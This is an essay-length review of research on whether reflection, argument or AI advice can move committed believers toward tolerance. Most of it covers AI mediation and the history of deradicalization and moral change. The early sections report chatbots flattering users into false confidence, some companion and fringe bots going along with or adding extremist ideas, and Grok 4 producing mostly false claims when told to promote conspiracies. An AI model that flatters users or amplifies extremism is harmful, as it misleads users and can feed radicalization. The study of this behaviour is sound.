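Reasoning well may not protect people from being misled by a flattering AI. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, describes a mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian who talks to such an AI. The user suggests a hunch, the AI confirms it, and the user becomes more confident and suggests a bolder version, which the AI also confirms. Even this perfectly rational user can become confident in a false belief. Idealized reflection usually means improving the person who reflects, but if the model is right, a bad source of advice could undo the improvement.

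### How chatbots respond to extremists

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, tested how ten chatbots respond to people with extremist views (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, 2026). Analysts posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. In some conversations the user was curious, in some he was already convinced, and in others he wanted to act. The analysts scored 1,800 responses from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

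| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | Responses scoring 4 or 5, out of about 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
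| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |

Arya is a chatbot from Gab, a social media platform popular with the far right. It often added extremist ideas that the user hadn't mentioned. Mainstream chatbots challenged or redirected the user in more than half of their responses. Companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, were more likely to go along with what the user said.

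Conversations tended to get riskier as they went on. Leaving out Arya, the average risk rose from 1.6 in the first response to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi sometimes began by rejecting an extremist claim and ended by repeating it. The mainstream chatbots were no more careful, on average, with users who wanted to act than with those who were only curious. Claude was the only one that consistently calmed the conversation. It recognized where the user's thinking was heading, and in one case suggested that the user talk to people he trusted.

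ISD tested chatbots, not people, so these scores don't show whether anyone would become more extreme. Dukić and colleagues describe a real case, in which a man went to Windsor in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II after long conversations with a Replika "girlfriend" he took for an angelic being. The chatbot did not call for terrorism, but it supported him as he came to see the killing as a moral act. We can't tell from one case how he would have behaved without the chatbot.

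*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) simulated radicalization with two copies of a small language model, one of which played a person with a realistic background. Reinforcing a belief the simulated person already held radicalized it more than promoting a new one did. This fits the worry about flattery, but a language model playing a person is weak evidence about people.

A chatbot's default behavior is also a poor guide to how it behaves under other instructions. Grok was among the safest chatbots in ISD's study, but when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the same version, Grok 4, to promote conspiracy theories, 82% of its factual claims were false. A sect that wrote its own instructions could make a mainstream model behave much more like Arya.

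### When believers choose their own adviser

The debunking experiments relied on volunteers, and few fanatics would volunteer. The researchers also picked the AI and told it which way to argue, and they mostly targeted beliefs that could be checked. If a believer abhors his neighbours' worship, an AI can give him evidence that they don't sacrifice children, but it has no comparable evidence that their worship doesn't offend God.

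Research on people close to violence has barely begun. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes only early observations from a programme exploring whether chatbots could help draw people at risk of violent extremism towards offline support.

Outside an experiment, believers can choose an AI that agrees with them. Gab's app entered Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026. Suppose an AI that challenges believers lowers their belief by 13 points, as in the experiment on antisemitic theories, and one that flatters them raises it by 5 (an invented figure). Average belief would rise if fewer than about 28% of believers chose the challenging AI and the rest chose the flattering one. Rabb and colleagues warn that believers might see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

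People may find an AI opponent easier to face than a human one. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) gave American partisans a choice between talking to a political opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death. On average, they were willing to think about death for nearly ten minutes to avoid a human opponent, but only about five to avoid an AI playing one.

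The AI's typical Republican cared less about the environment than real Republicans do. But Democrats had imagined Republicans as caring even less, so talking to the AI made their picture more accurate. Believers who would never talk to a heretic might likewise learn something from an AI playing one, even if the portrayal is flawed.

Believers might also listen to a dissenter who seemed to be on their own side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) studied 1,983 American adults who talked politics with a chatbot. Polarization fell when a chatbot aligned with their own party unexpectedly disagreed with them, or when one aligned with the other party unexpectedly agreed. So a believer might consider objections from an adviser that shared his creed, even if he would reject them from an outsider. But someone would have to build such an adviser, and his religious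 leaders might forbid him to use it.

### AI as a mediator

A mediator doesn't have to change anyone's mind about who is right. In 2024, researchers mostly at Google DeepMind introduced an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach understanding through free and equal discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

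1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements, perhaps 32, that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank these statements.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to find the best statements, and the members choose between them.
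5. The members criticize the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to draft better ones.

People endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions their fair weight, and the versions revised in response to the criticisms gave them somewhat more.

The Habermas Machine's voting rule counts only the order in which people rank the statements, so nobody gains by overstating how strongly they feel. This deals with a problem from the model of sharing and fighting, in which believers could gain a larger share by exaggerating their hatred. The rule also gives someone who would die for a cause no more weight than someone with a slight preference.

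*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's objection that using AI to optimize for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to work out their own views. Agreement on a statement may also not be enough for a settlement, because followers of two creeds could endorse a vague sentence about peace and still both want the same temple.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a successor in which people delegate the discussion to AI representatives, because the earlier system required everyone to read, write and keep returning. A believer could then take part without meeting people he considers heretics. His representative might find a bargain he would never have looked for, but it would still need his agreement.

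*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) also describes a trial of AI mediation in a real conflict. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including people from Gaza, used it to produce joint statements that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. Some of these statements were demands to world leaders. This is impressive in the middle of a war, but peacebuilders already want a settlement. The moral absolutists among Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees would be a much harder test.

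### Whether a weaker belief makes people readier to share

Conversations with AI could make a settlement easier by reducing hatred. The gain in favourability among people who had disliked Jews suggests that correcting a false belief can reduce it. Lira Luttges and colleagues found a similar effect among Democrats who talked to an AI Republican. On a 100-point scale, they rated Republicans at 29, compared with 17 among Democrats who had discussed cats and dogs with an AI. In a later experiment, most of the improvement faded within a week.

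In another of their experiments, people could choose between talking to a real opponent and thinking about death. Of those who had first chatted with an AI opponent, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The difference is modest, but it is a difference in behavior, and willingness to meet the other side is useful in any negotiation.

Walter measured sharing more directly. After the conversations about immigration, participants divided a dollar between themselves and someone who had started on the opposite side of the issue. Talking to the AI made people feel that their opponents were morally more like them, but it had no significant effect on how much money they gave. All the participants had received some form of persuasion, so the experiment couldn't show whether they gave more than they would have without it. Dividing a dollar also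 involves neither a threat of war nor a religious prohibition.

Changing what people think and changing what they do seem to be largely separate. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026), AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support various causes. In the second of two experiments, the conversations made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. For example, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions and the least effective way to get them to sign.

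An AI might therefore talk someone into signing a peace agreement without changing their values, which would make them a reluctant settler. However, the effect on signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. This suggests AI would be better at getting moderates to act on their tolerance than at getting exclusivists to sign. It might be just as good at getting sympathizers of a violent movement to act, although joining a war demands far more than signing a petition.

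## What has led committed extremists to change their minds?

Few of the volunteers who argued with chatbots had risked anything for their beliefs. Members of violent movements have killed for theirs, or lost friends and years of their lives, and many eventually stop fighting. They are the closest real examples of the fanatics whom idealized reflection would have to persuade, so it matters whether they stopped because they reconsidered their beliefs or because fighting had come to require too much sacrifice.

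### Giving up violence without giving up the cause

A former member of ETA, the group that fought for an independent Basque country, told the researcher Fernando Reinares that "my way of thinking about the armed struggle hasn't changed in the least". He had given ETA three years and felt he had done enough. Another member left because he was nearly forty and about to get married. *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014) quotes both men, who had disengaged without deradicalizing. People can also lose faith in a group's ideas and stay in it. *Disengagement from Ideologically-Based and Violent Organizations* (Windisch, Simi and colleagues, 2017) excluded 14 studies of such people because the review was about why people leave.

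Accepting a share requires something between disengagement and deradicalization. Windisch and colleagues define deradicalization as rejecting the extremist ideology and embracing mainstream values. A settlement needs less than that, since it would be enough for believers to keep their ideology but refrain from imposing it on others. Disengagement may be too little. A fighter who goes home can leave his comrades to carry on, and a movement that lays down its weapons can still try to bring the whole country under its law.

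Programmes for extremists usually try to get people out of a group or away from violence, and only sometimes encourage them to abandon an extremist identity (Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues, 2025, *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*). Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, found no agreement on what would count as reforming a terrorist. Much of the evidence is therefore about what people did, with little about what they believed.

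### The reasons people give for leaving

Windisch and colleagues reviewed 114 studies of people who had left terrorist groups, street gangs, cults, social movements and mainstream religions. Thirty-six were about terrorism.

| Reason for leaving | Terrorism studies that reported it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Disillusionment | 21 |
| Relationships outside the group | 20 |
| Violence | 19 |
| Time in prison or other confinement | 9 |
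| Infighting | 7 |
| Disloyalty among members | 6 |
| Prospect of a job | 4 |
| Prospect of education | 4 |
| Fear of confinement | 2 |

The table has no separate row for doctrinal doubt. Some of it may be counted under disillusionment, but the review defines disillusionment as a gap between what people expected of the group and what they found. For example, some right-wing extremists joined to fight "racial enemies" and discovered that their main targets were their own comrades. The table also has no row for exhaustion, though the review mentions members who burned out after repeated fights with one another.

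The violence row looks more like moral reflection. In 14 of those 19 studies, people disapproved of the group's violence, while in the other five they had suffered from it themselves. But the review groups people who thought violence was wrong with people who thought it no longer worked. The figures also count studies, not people, so they can't show how many extremists left for each reason. Since the review left out studies of people who changed their beliefs but stayed, it probably understates how often extremists question their doctrine.

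Individual cases show how mixed the motives can be. Kruglanski and colleagues interviewed Nur, a former senior member of the Abu Sayyaf Group in the Philippines, who was disgusted by its habit of kidnapping innocent people for ransom. He also missed his family and his profession. He might have stayed if his comrades had behaved better. By contrast, one ETA prisoner spent his first months in jail reading the Gospels systematically and came to repent of what he had done.

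Another ETA member in effect settled for a share. In 1979 the Spanish parliament approved a statute giving the Basques autonomy and their own elected parliament. Some militants insisted that the goal had always been full independence, but he concluded that his comrades would never win it by killing.

Research on the subject is still thin. CREST's *A Systematic Review of Post-2017 Research on Disengagement and Deradicalisation* found 95 reports worth analysing among more than 83,000 documents.

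### The Tamil Tigers in detention

From 1983 to 2009 the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought for a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority. After defeating them, the government sent about 12,000 people to what it called rehabilitation centres. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues, 2018) is the best quantitative study of whether such a programme changes beliefs.

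Detained Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka took classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. They also had counselling and met successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars. Staff separated leaders from followers. In Saudi Arabia and several other countries, clerics debate scripture with prisoners, but the Sri Lankan programme had no religious element because the Tigers were nationalists. The researchers theorize that people join violent groups largely because they want to matter, and will need violence less if they can earn respect another way.

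Webber and colleagues compared 490 detainees in the full programme with 111 who received only a minimal version. Both groups answered five questions about their support for violent extremism and 11 about feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance, at the beginning and end of a year. Support for extremism fell among detainees in the full programme, and by more than among those in the minimal one. Detainees who came to feel less insignificant tended to support extremism less, while those who kept up ties with other former fighters tended to support it more.

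In a second study, 179 former detainees who had been through the programme and gone home were less extreme than 144 Tamils who had taken no part in the uprising.

The conditions make these answers hard to trust, because anyone who still favoured armed struggle had good reason to hide it. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, a fierce critique on the website of the Tamil association Ilankai Tamil Sangam, points out that centre staff were present while the researchers collected their data. Detainees had no lawyers, and UN investigators named eight of the centres as places where abuses such as torture and sexual violence occurred.

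Both groups were in detention, so fear alone doesn't explain why the full programme had more effect. But a year of mentoring also teaches people what their mentors hope to hear. The comparison with neighbours is even weaker, because many released detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received surprise visits at home. An honest answer could have been riskier for them than for people nobody was watching.

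Many of the detainees may never have been extremists. Officials had told people in the post-war camps to declare themselves if they had spent even a day with the Tigers, and the programme also took in civilians. Sapan News' *What has a little-known post-war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026) describes one who had volunteered as a medical worker in a government hospital. By the government's count, only 1,351 detainees, about 11%, had been leaders or heavily involved in operations. A conscript who never believed in the cause has no extremist belief to give up, and could easily seem more moderate than a neighbour who did.

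The critique also says that two of the study's authors had links to the programme, although the paper described the researchers as unaffiliated with the government. Even if the results are sound, they may not apply to a movement that still hopes to win. XCEPT (2022), a review of prison programmes, stresses that the Tigers had already suffered total military defeat.

If the programme worked, it did so mainly by giving detainees another source of self-respect. It did not depend on persuading them that Tamils were better off without their own state. More facts and clearer reasoning would not by themselves provide that self-respect, so the programme is weak evidence that idealized reflection would change extremists' minds. START's *Countering Jihadist Ideology among Detainees* summarizes research on the same detainees, which found that those with a stronger need for definite answers were more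 supportive of armed struggle. They might find an invitation to reconsider everything the least attractive part of any programme.

### How Egyptian jihadists argued themselves out of war

Doctrine was central when al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya (the Islamic Group), one of Egypt's two main jihadist organizations, changed course. *From Violence to Moderation* (Hamzawy and Grebowski, 2010) traces how its jailed leaders began to revise its teachings in 1997 and completely renounced violence by 2002. The leaders eventually published some 25 volumes. According to MERIP's *What Does the Gama'a Islamiyya Want Now* (2010), one leader, Najih Ibrahim, wrote most of the group's literature both before and after the change. This could mean that he changed his mind, or that he was good at defending whatever the group was doing.

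The revisions kept the old religious concepts and gave them new meanings.

| Concept | Before the revisions | After the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Jihad | Violent struggle had become an end in itself | A means of protecting Islam, forbidden unless it will certainly help at little cost |
| Takfir (declaring a Muslim to be an unbeliever) | Members condemned other Egyptians and used this to justify attacking them | Only God knows what someone believes, and only qualified scholars may judge in extreme cases |
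| Hisba (the duty to call for good and forbid evil) | Members attacked unveiled women, drinkers and video shops | Individuals may preach and advise, but enforcement belongs to the state |
| A ruler who does not apply Islamic law | An infidel to overthrow | Perhaps negligent or constrained, and nobody may rebel violently even if he is an infidel |

Their main argument against the war went roughly like this:

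1. Islam's essential interests include protecting each Muslim's religion, life, mind, family and prosperity.
2. High standards of public morality and the full application of Islamic law are secondary interests.
3. Nobody may sacrifice an essential interest for a secondary one.
4. The war against the Egyptian state cost Muslim lives and damaged Muslim society without achieving its goals.
5. The war was therefore illegitimate as well as a failure.

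A devout reader could follow every step without accepting any secular idea. *The Egyptian Islamic Group's Critique of Al-Qaeda's Interpretation of Jihad* (Kamolnick, 2013) quotes an interview in which Ibrahim said of al-Qaeda that "their aim is jihad, and our aim is Islam". On Ibrahim's account, the Islamic Group's leaders had always wanted to serve Islam but had been wrong about how to do it. Their mistake was like Fred's about the diamond in Yudkowsky's essay, and better reasoning could correct it without changing what they valued most.

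The group had given up taking Egypt by force, but it had not settled for a share of the country. Its members still wanted Islamic law in full and a more Islamic society. They still denounced secular ideologies, though they now accepted that secular parties would go on existing. They were willing to stand for parliament, but saw no need to stay there if doing so did nothing for Islam. They promised safety to Christians and Jews who lived in peace with Muslims, but still held that a state ruled by Islamic law should place non-Muslims under a separate code of rights and duties.

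Some of the new arguments would also hold up better than others if the group grew stronger. The argument that only God knows who is a true believer doesn't depend on how many fighters the group has, but an argument about the harm war does can change with the circumstances. For example, Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, an ideologue of the other main organization, al-Jihad, ruled in a 2007 document he wrote in prison that jihadists may not fight an enemy unless their own strength is comparable. In the model of sharing and fighting, this rule depends on the chance of winning, so it supports a truce only while that chance is low.

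### Defeat, pressure and what happened afterwards

By the late 1990s the Egyptian security forces had killed, jailed or driven abroad large numbers of militants. Al-Gama'a was struggling to recruit, and religious Egyptians were turning to peaceful groups. The revisions would probably not have happened without this defeat, because their case against the war was based on the war's failure.

It is less clear whether rewards from the state led to the change. The leaders made their offer before the government rewarded it. The Washington Institute reports that officials were sceptical at first, and only later allowed visits and arranged for the leaders to tour prisons and persuade their followers. Spollen reports in *Founder of Islamic Jihad renounces violence in new book* that from 2003 the government released thousands of members of banned Islamist groups on condition that they renounce violence.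 The leaders could have foreseen some such reward when they made their offer in 1997.

Some militants accused the state of co-opting them. Egypt Independent reported that Habib al-Adly, the interior minister who had run the crackdown, also claimed credit for the revisions, but he was on trial at the time and had a strong motive to do so. Hamzawy and Grebowski think the change was genuine. They cite Kamal Habib, a former leader of al-Jihad, who said it followed years of debate and several attempts to launch such an initiative.

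Ordinary members may have done much less thinking than their leaders. Al-Gama'a was a cohesive organization whose members had reason to trust the men who spoke to them in prison. But al-Jihad was scattered across several countries, and al-Sharif's document divided it. Ayman al-Zawahiri, by then a top al-Qaeda leader, wrote a long refutation of it.

The 2011 revolution removed much of the pressure. Ibrahim told an Egyptian newspaper that no member of the group broke the law in the chaos that followed, and that members had guarded police stations, churches and banks. Dialogue Across Borders repeats the claim, but Ibrahim was not a neutral witness. The army's removal of an Islamist president in 2013 was a harder test. First Things' *Can Muslims Reject Violence* (2015) reports that Asim Abd al-Majid, a member of the group's council who had signed the original initiative, was still threatening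 Egyptians, and Christians in particular, in November 2014. He called the army's action an illegitimate coup. Evidently, the same arguments had not persuaded all the signatories equally.

### The Libyan "Corrective Studies"

In September 2009 six jailed leaders of the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group published a similar 417-page work, the "Corrective Studies". They renounced their war against Muammar Qaddafi and rejected al-Qaeda's ideology, but still accepted defensive jihad against an occupying power. The incentives were more obvious than in Egypt. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *LIFG Revisions Posing Critical Challenge to Al-Qa'ida*, the book came out of nearly three years of talks with the government. Fox News' *Libya Releases 88 Militants After De-Radicalization Program* reported that one prisoner who had served 12 years of a life sentence went free after a three-year programme.

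A researcher who met the group's leaders described the releases as a political choice to demobilize fighters (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). There were few signs that many of the prisoners had given up their beliefs. In 2011 Abdelhakim Belhaj, the group's former commander and one of the six authors, led rebels in the battle for Tripoli. The war was a popular uprising rather than a jihadist campaign, but it was against the ruler he had promised to stop fighting.

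### What reconviction rates leave out

Governments often judge success by how many released prisoners reoffend, and the figures look reassuring. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) followed 407 people with terrorism convictions. Courts convicted 76 (18.7%) of a further offence, most often a traffic violation, but only 10 (2.5%) of another terrorism offence. Most studies find a terrorism reoffending rate between 1% and 5%.

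The Belgian figure leaves out 208 people convicted in their absence, many of whom may have died or stayed abroad. Excluding them was reasonable, since nobody could follow what they did next, but those who never came home may include some of the most committed. If 50 of them had carried on fighting, the rate for the whole group of 615 would be about 10%. The database also doesn't show who was still in prison, and it misses people who die during an attack. Thomas Renard notes in a 2020 review for the Combating Terrorism Center that two men who carried out stabbings in London soon after leaving prison would not count as repeat offenders, because they died before anyone could convict them.

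Much higher estimates of recidivism have problems too. By 2019, American intelligence officials had confirmed that 17% of former Guantanamo detainees had returned to terrorism and suspected another 14%, but most of the detainees had never been convicted of anything. An estimate of almost 65% came from terrorists' autobiographies, and Sageman (2021) objects in *On Recidivism* that people who write memoirs are not typical. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* cites a French study which found that 60% of those who left to fight in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Iraq between 1986 and 2011 committed a new terrorist offence after coming home. They had been committed enough to travel to a war, which probably explains part of the difference from the lower estimates.

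None of these figures measures belief. The ETA veteran who hadn't changed his mind at all would count as a success. Long sentences and close surveillance can keep a convinced extremist from acting, and the criminologist Omi Hodwitz has suggested, according to HSToday, that some may get better at hiding what they do.

The most encouraging figure for a share-based settlement comes from Northern Ireland. Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, the authorities released 453 paramilitary prisoners, and by 2011 they had recalled only 10 of them for involvement in terrorism. The agreement set up a power-sharing government and let people keep wanting a united Ireland or union with Britain. It didn't require the prisoners to change their beliefs, but they knew they could go back to prison if they returned to violence.

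### Plans for AI in prevention work

A chatbot could in principle debate doctrine with far more people than Najih Ibrahim could reach on a prison tour. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026), published by GNET, reports a research team's early observations on using such tools to prevent and counter violent extremism (P/CVE). Blasiak thinks, however, that they should stay in low-risk settings, at an early stage of someone's involvement, with a human ready to take over. Practitioners at the team's workshops agreed that a chatbot should support human relationships, not replace them. They worried that one badly timed message, or the discovery that a "person" was a machine, could permanently stop someone from seeking help. They did not agree on when a worker should step in, which makes it hard to decide what a chatbot should do.

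Blasiak describes the approach as largely untested in this field, and there appear to be no trials on committed extremists. Older research on arguments against extremism has the same gap. The systematic review *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* covers 19 studies, most of them on university and high school students.

### Telling reflection apart from incentives

Prison gave the Egyptian leaders years to think and a strong reason to recant, so we can't tell from their writings alone which mattered more. The reception of al-Sharif's document allows a rough comparison between members of al-Jihad in prison and those abroad. Revisionist ideas spread mainly among the prisoners, while much of the organization abroad stayed with al-Qaeda. Both groups could read the same arguments, but only the prisoners stood to gain from accepting them. However, the members abroad also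 had different comrades and enemies, and the most determined members may have been the ones who left Egypt.

A better test would randomly assign some prisoners to debates about doctrine and others to job training. Release dates would not depend on what prisoners said, their answers would be confidential, and researchers would follow both groups for years after the police stopped watching them. XCEPT found no prison study that meets the highest scientific standard, so for now the evidence that argument changes committed extremists' minds comes from a handful of cases.

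Even a perfect experiment could not separate the two completely, because defeat is also evidence. The leaders of al-Gama'a learned from losing that their war would kill many Muslims and would not bring an Islamic state, and they built a religious argument on those facts. If someone had convincingly shown them this in the 1970s, Egypt might have been spared two decades of violence. Later movements could learn the same lesson from AI advisers' good forecasts, without a war. But the same advisers might tell a stronger movement that it would win quickly and with little loss, and the argument from essential and secondary interests would then give it much less reason to hold back.

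## Did past moral change come from reflection?

The leaders of al-Gama'a revised their doctrine in prison over about five years. The Catholic Church took a century to make a comparable change, which its bishops adopted by a free vote. Such histories give some idea of how far argument can make people tolerant, and how much depends on power, wealth or contact with outsiders.

### The Catholic Church and the rights of error

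Until the 1960s, the usual Catholic teaching was that error has no rights. Pope Pius IX's Syllabus of Errors, a list of condemned opinions from 1864, included the opinion that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. People can have a right only to what is true and good.
2. Catholicism is the true religion, so other religions are in error.
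3. Nobody therefore has a right to practise or spread another religion in public, although nobody may force a person to become a Catholic.
4. A Catholic government should restrict other religions where it can, and may put up with them where restriction would do more harm than good.

The Church asked for freedom where Catholics were few and for privilege where they were many. Murray and Graham call this a double standard in *Declaration on Religious Liberty and Declaration on the Relationship of the Church* (1966). It was a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, except that the Church had made it official doctrine.

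The Second Vatican Council replaced this teaching in *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), its declaration on religious freedom. The declaration kept the old doctrine that people have a right not to be forced to act against their beliefs, and added a right not to be stopped from acting on them. Both rights hold only within the limits of public order.

John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit who helped to draft the declaration, had worked out how a Catholic could accept this. In his 1964 essay *The Problem of Religious Freedom*, he separated the moral question about conscience from the constitutional question about what the law should do. He kept the first step of the old argument, and still thought that nobody has a right to believe what is false. But a right to religious freedom, as he understood it, is only a claim that other people refrain from using force, and it is true and good that they should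 refrain. So the third step doesn't follow from the first two.

The bishops argued that force in religion is wrong because faith has to be free to count as faith, people are responsible for their own religious decisions, and acts of worship concern matters outside a government's authority. According to *The Declaration on Religious Freedom*, the first two drafts based the right to religious freedom on the dictates of conscience. Murray considered this dangerous because it suggested that a person's conscience decides what is right. The final version bases the right on human dignity, so people keep the right even if they make no effort to find the truth.

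The Church kept its claim to be the "one true religion". The bishops repeated that everyone must seek the truth and embrace it, and they left untouched the traditional teaching on what individuals and societies owe the Church. A bishop could vote for the declaration, and so for tolerating his Protestant neighbours, while still thinking them gravely mistaken. Catholics still disagree about how much the Church conceded. Murray wrote that the Church now claims "freedom, nothing more", but a critique in the Catholic theological journal Living Tradition disputes this.

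### What moved the bishops

The argument alone can't explain the timing. According to the Council, the idea that faith must be free goes back to the Church Fathers, so Catholics had held the main premise for well over a thousand years without concluding that governments should leave heretics alone.

Events had made the conclusion more attractive. Kleinz, in *Vatican II on Religious Freedom*, points out that the United Nations had declared its support for religious freedom in 1948, and the World Council of Churches in 1948 and 1961. Murray admitted that the Church was late. Communist governments were persecuting Catholics, and the Church could hardly demand from them a freedom that it denied to others. Murray's notes describe people's growing sense of their dignity as a good that had come out of the evil of totalitarianism. American Catholics had lived beside Protestants for generations under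 a constitution that favoured neither.

Pressure doesn't fully explain the change either. The old teaching already allowed Catholics to tolerate other religions when circumstances required it, so the bishops could have adapted to the modern world without changing doctrine. Instead they argued for two years, through six versions of the text, about 120 speeches and some 600 written comments. Murray says the Council gave reasons so that nobody would think it was accepting religious freedom merely on pragmatic grounds.

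For many opponents, the main obstacle was the question of whether doctrine could develop at all. Murray, in *The Declaration on Religious Freedom*, treats this as a difference between people who think of truths as timeless and people who are conscious of history. The second group could see a ruling from 1864 as an answer to the problems of its time. A creed's rules for revising itself may therefore matter as much as its current teaching about outsiders.

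The Church's authorities also controlled when the discussion happened. Murray writes in *Religious Freedom* that the Council's first great achievement was to allow a free debate, after more than a decade in which theologians could not have one. If each creed's leaders could decide which arguments their followers heard during a long reflection, some creeds might never have a free debate.

A principled commitment to tolerance should hold even where the believers are strong. Spain was an overwhelmingly Catholic dictatorship, and its 1953 agreement with the Vatican named Catholicism as the nation's only religion. The declaration prompted Spain to pass a law in 1967 that gave other faiths limited legal protection.

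### How the Mormons came to disapprove of polygamy

The Mormon Church changed under much more direct pressure. By the time Wilford Woodruff announced the end of plural marriage in 1890, the federal government had imprisoned hundreds of Mormon men, dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and begun to seize its property. Woodruff later said that God had shown him what would happen if Mormons continued the practice, including the loss of their temples. Some leaders quietly approved new plural marriages for years afterwards, and the Church had to issue a second ban in 1904.

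Mormons' beliefs about polygamy seem to have changed after their conduct did. Some of the most committed polygamists formed breakaway sects, leaving the main Church to people who minded the ban less. Later generations grew up in monogamous families and wanted other Americans to accept them. Forethought argues that people have strong practical reasons to conform outwardly to the society around them, and that conforming often eventually changes their beliefs. All of this could happen without anyone weighing the case for polygamy, and the revelation that introduced it is still in Mormon scripture.

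This is encouraging for a peace that people accept reluctantly, because their grandchildren might keep it sincerely. But Mormons practised polygamy among themselves without demanding it of their neighbours, and the federal government was the side that refused to leave the other alone. Forethought's other examples include Germany and Japan, which embraced democratic values after the Second World War, and the many peoples who adopted their conquerors' religion. If enforced conduct can turn into sincere belief under almost any victor, the later believers' sincerity is not evidence that the victor was right.

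### Why Britain turned against the slave trade

Hardly anyone in Britain around 1700 wanted to abolish the slave trade. *Abolitionist Ideas*, a podcast episode with the historian John Coffey, notes that people might call slavery a moral evil, but nobody suggested they could get rid of it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. So the change was partly in what people believed was possible, not only in what they believed was right.

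Historians have long disagreed about why Britain turned against slavery. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that it did so because its sugar colonies had become less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it. If Drescher is right, Britain acted against its own economic interest, which makes moral conviction a more plausible cause.

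Even with conviction, abolition may have needed unusual circumstances. Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people questioned slavery in many civilizations, but only the British movement achieved lasting success. If abolition had been inevitable, he argues, several independent movements should have appeared. Britain may have spread abolition before later movements could begin, but that doesn't explain why none had lasting success in the thousands of years before. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that the American Revolution created the conditions for the British movement but did not cause it. Britain and the American patriots blamed each other for slavery, so opposing it became a way to look better than the enemy.

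Debate over slavery drove some Protestants further apart. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how some attacked slavery ever more forcefully while others, reading the same Bible, defended it ever more idealistically. Earlier generations had mostly thought of slavery as a tolerable evil, so the debate had made the views of slavery's defenders worse.

Abolition did not require most slaveholders to change their minds. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid owners £20 million in compensation and made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners for years as "apprentices". Forethought notes that British pressure then led many other countries to abolish slavery and the slave trade. In the United States, abolition took a civil war. Argument and campaigning won over much of the British public, but many of the people who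 profited from slavery gave it up because they were paid or forced to.

### Elizabeth Anderson on learning through conflict

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people learned slavery was wrong mainly through conflict and practical trial. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that thinking about imaginary cases is a weak guide to morality. Her reason is that people often regret even real decisions they made carefully and with all the information they could get, and they take imaginary decisions less seriously.

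One of her examples is the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. He thought women should have equal rights at once, because withholding equality violated their rights. He thought slavery violated the slaves' rights too, but he proposed to free them so gradually that many would remain slaves for decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. Anderson takes this difference as a sign of bias, since he applied the principle fully only to people more like himself.

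Slaveholders had arguments too, and many were sincere. They claimed that slaves lived better than northern factory workers, whose employers dismissed them whenever trade was bad. Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping to the north, while no free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. She counts escaping, breaking tools, petitioning and boycotting sugar as "contention", which is any practice people use to challenge a rule and interfere with its working. *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson 2013) extends the term to lawsuits and revolutions.

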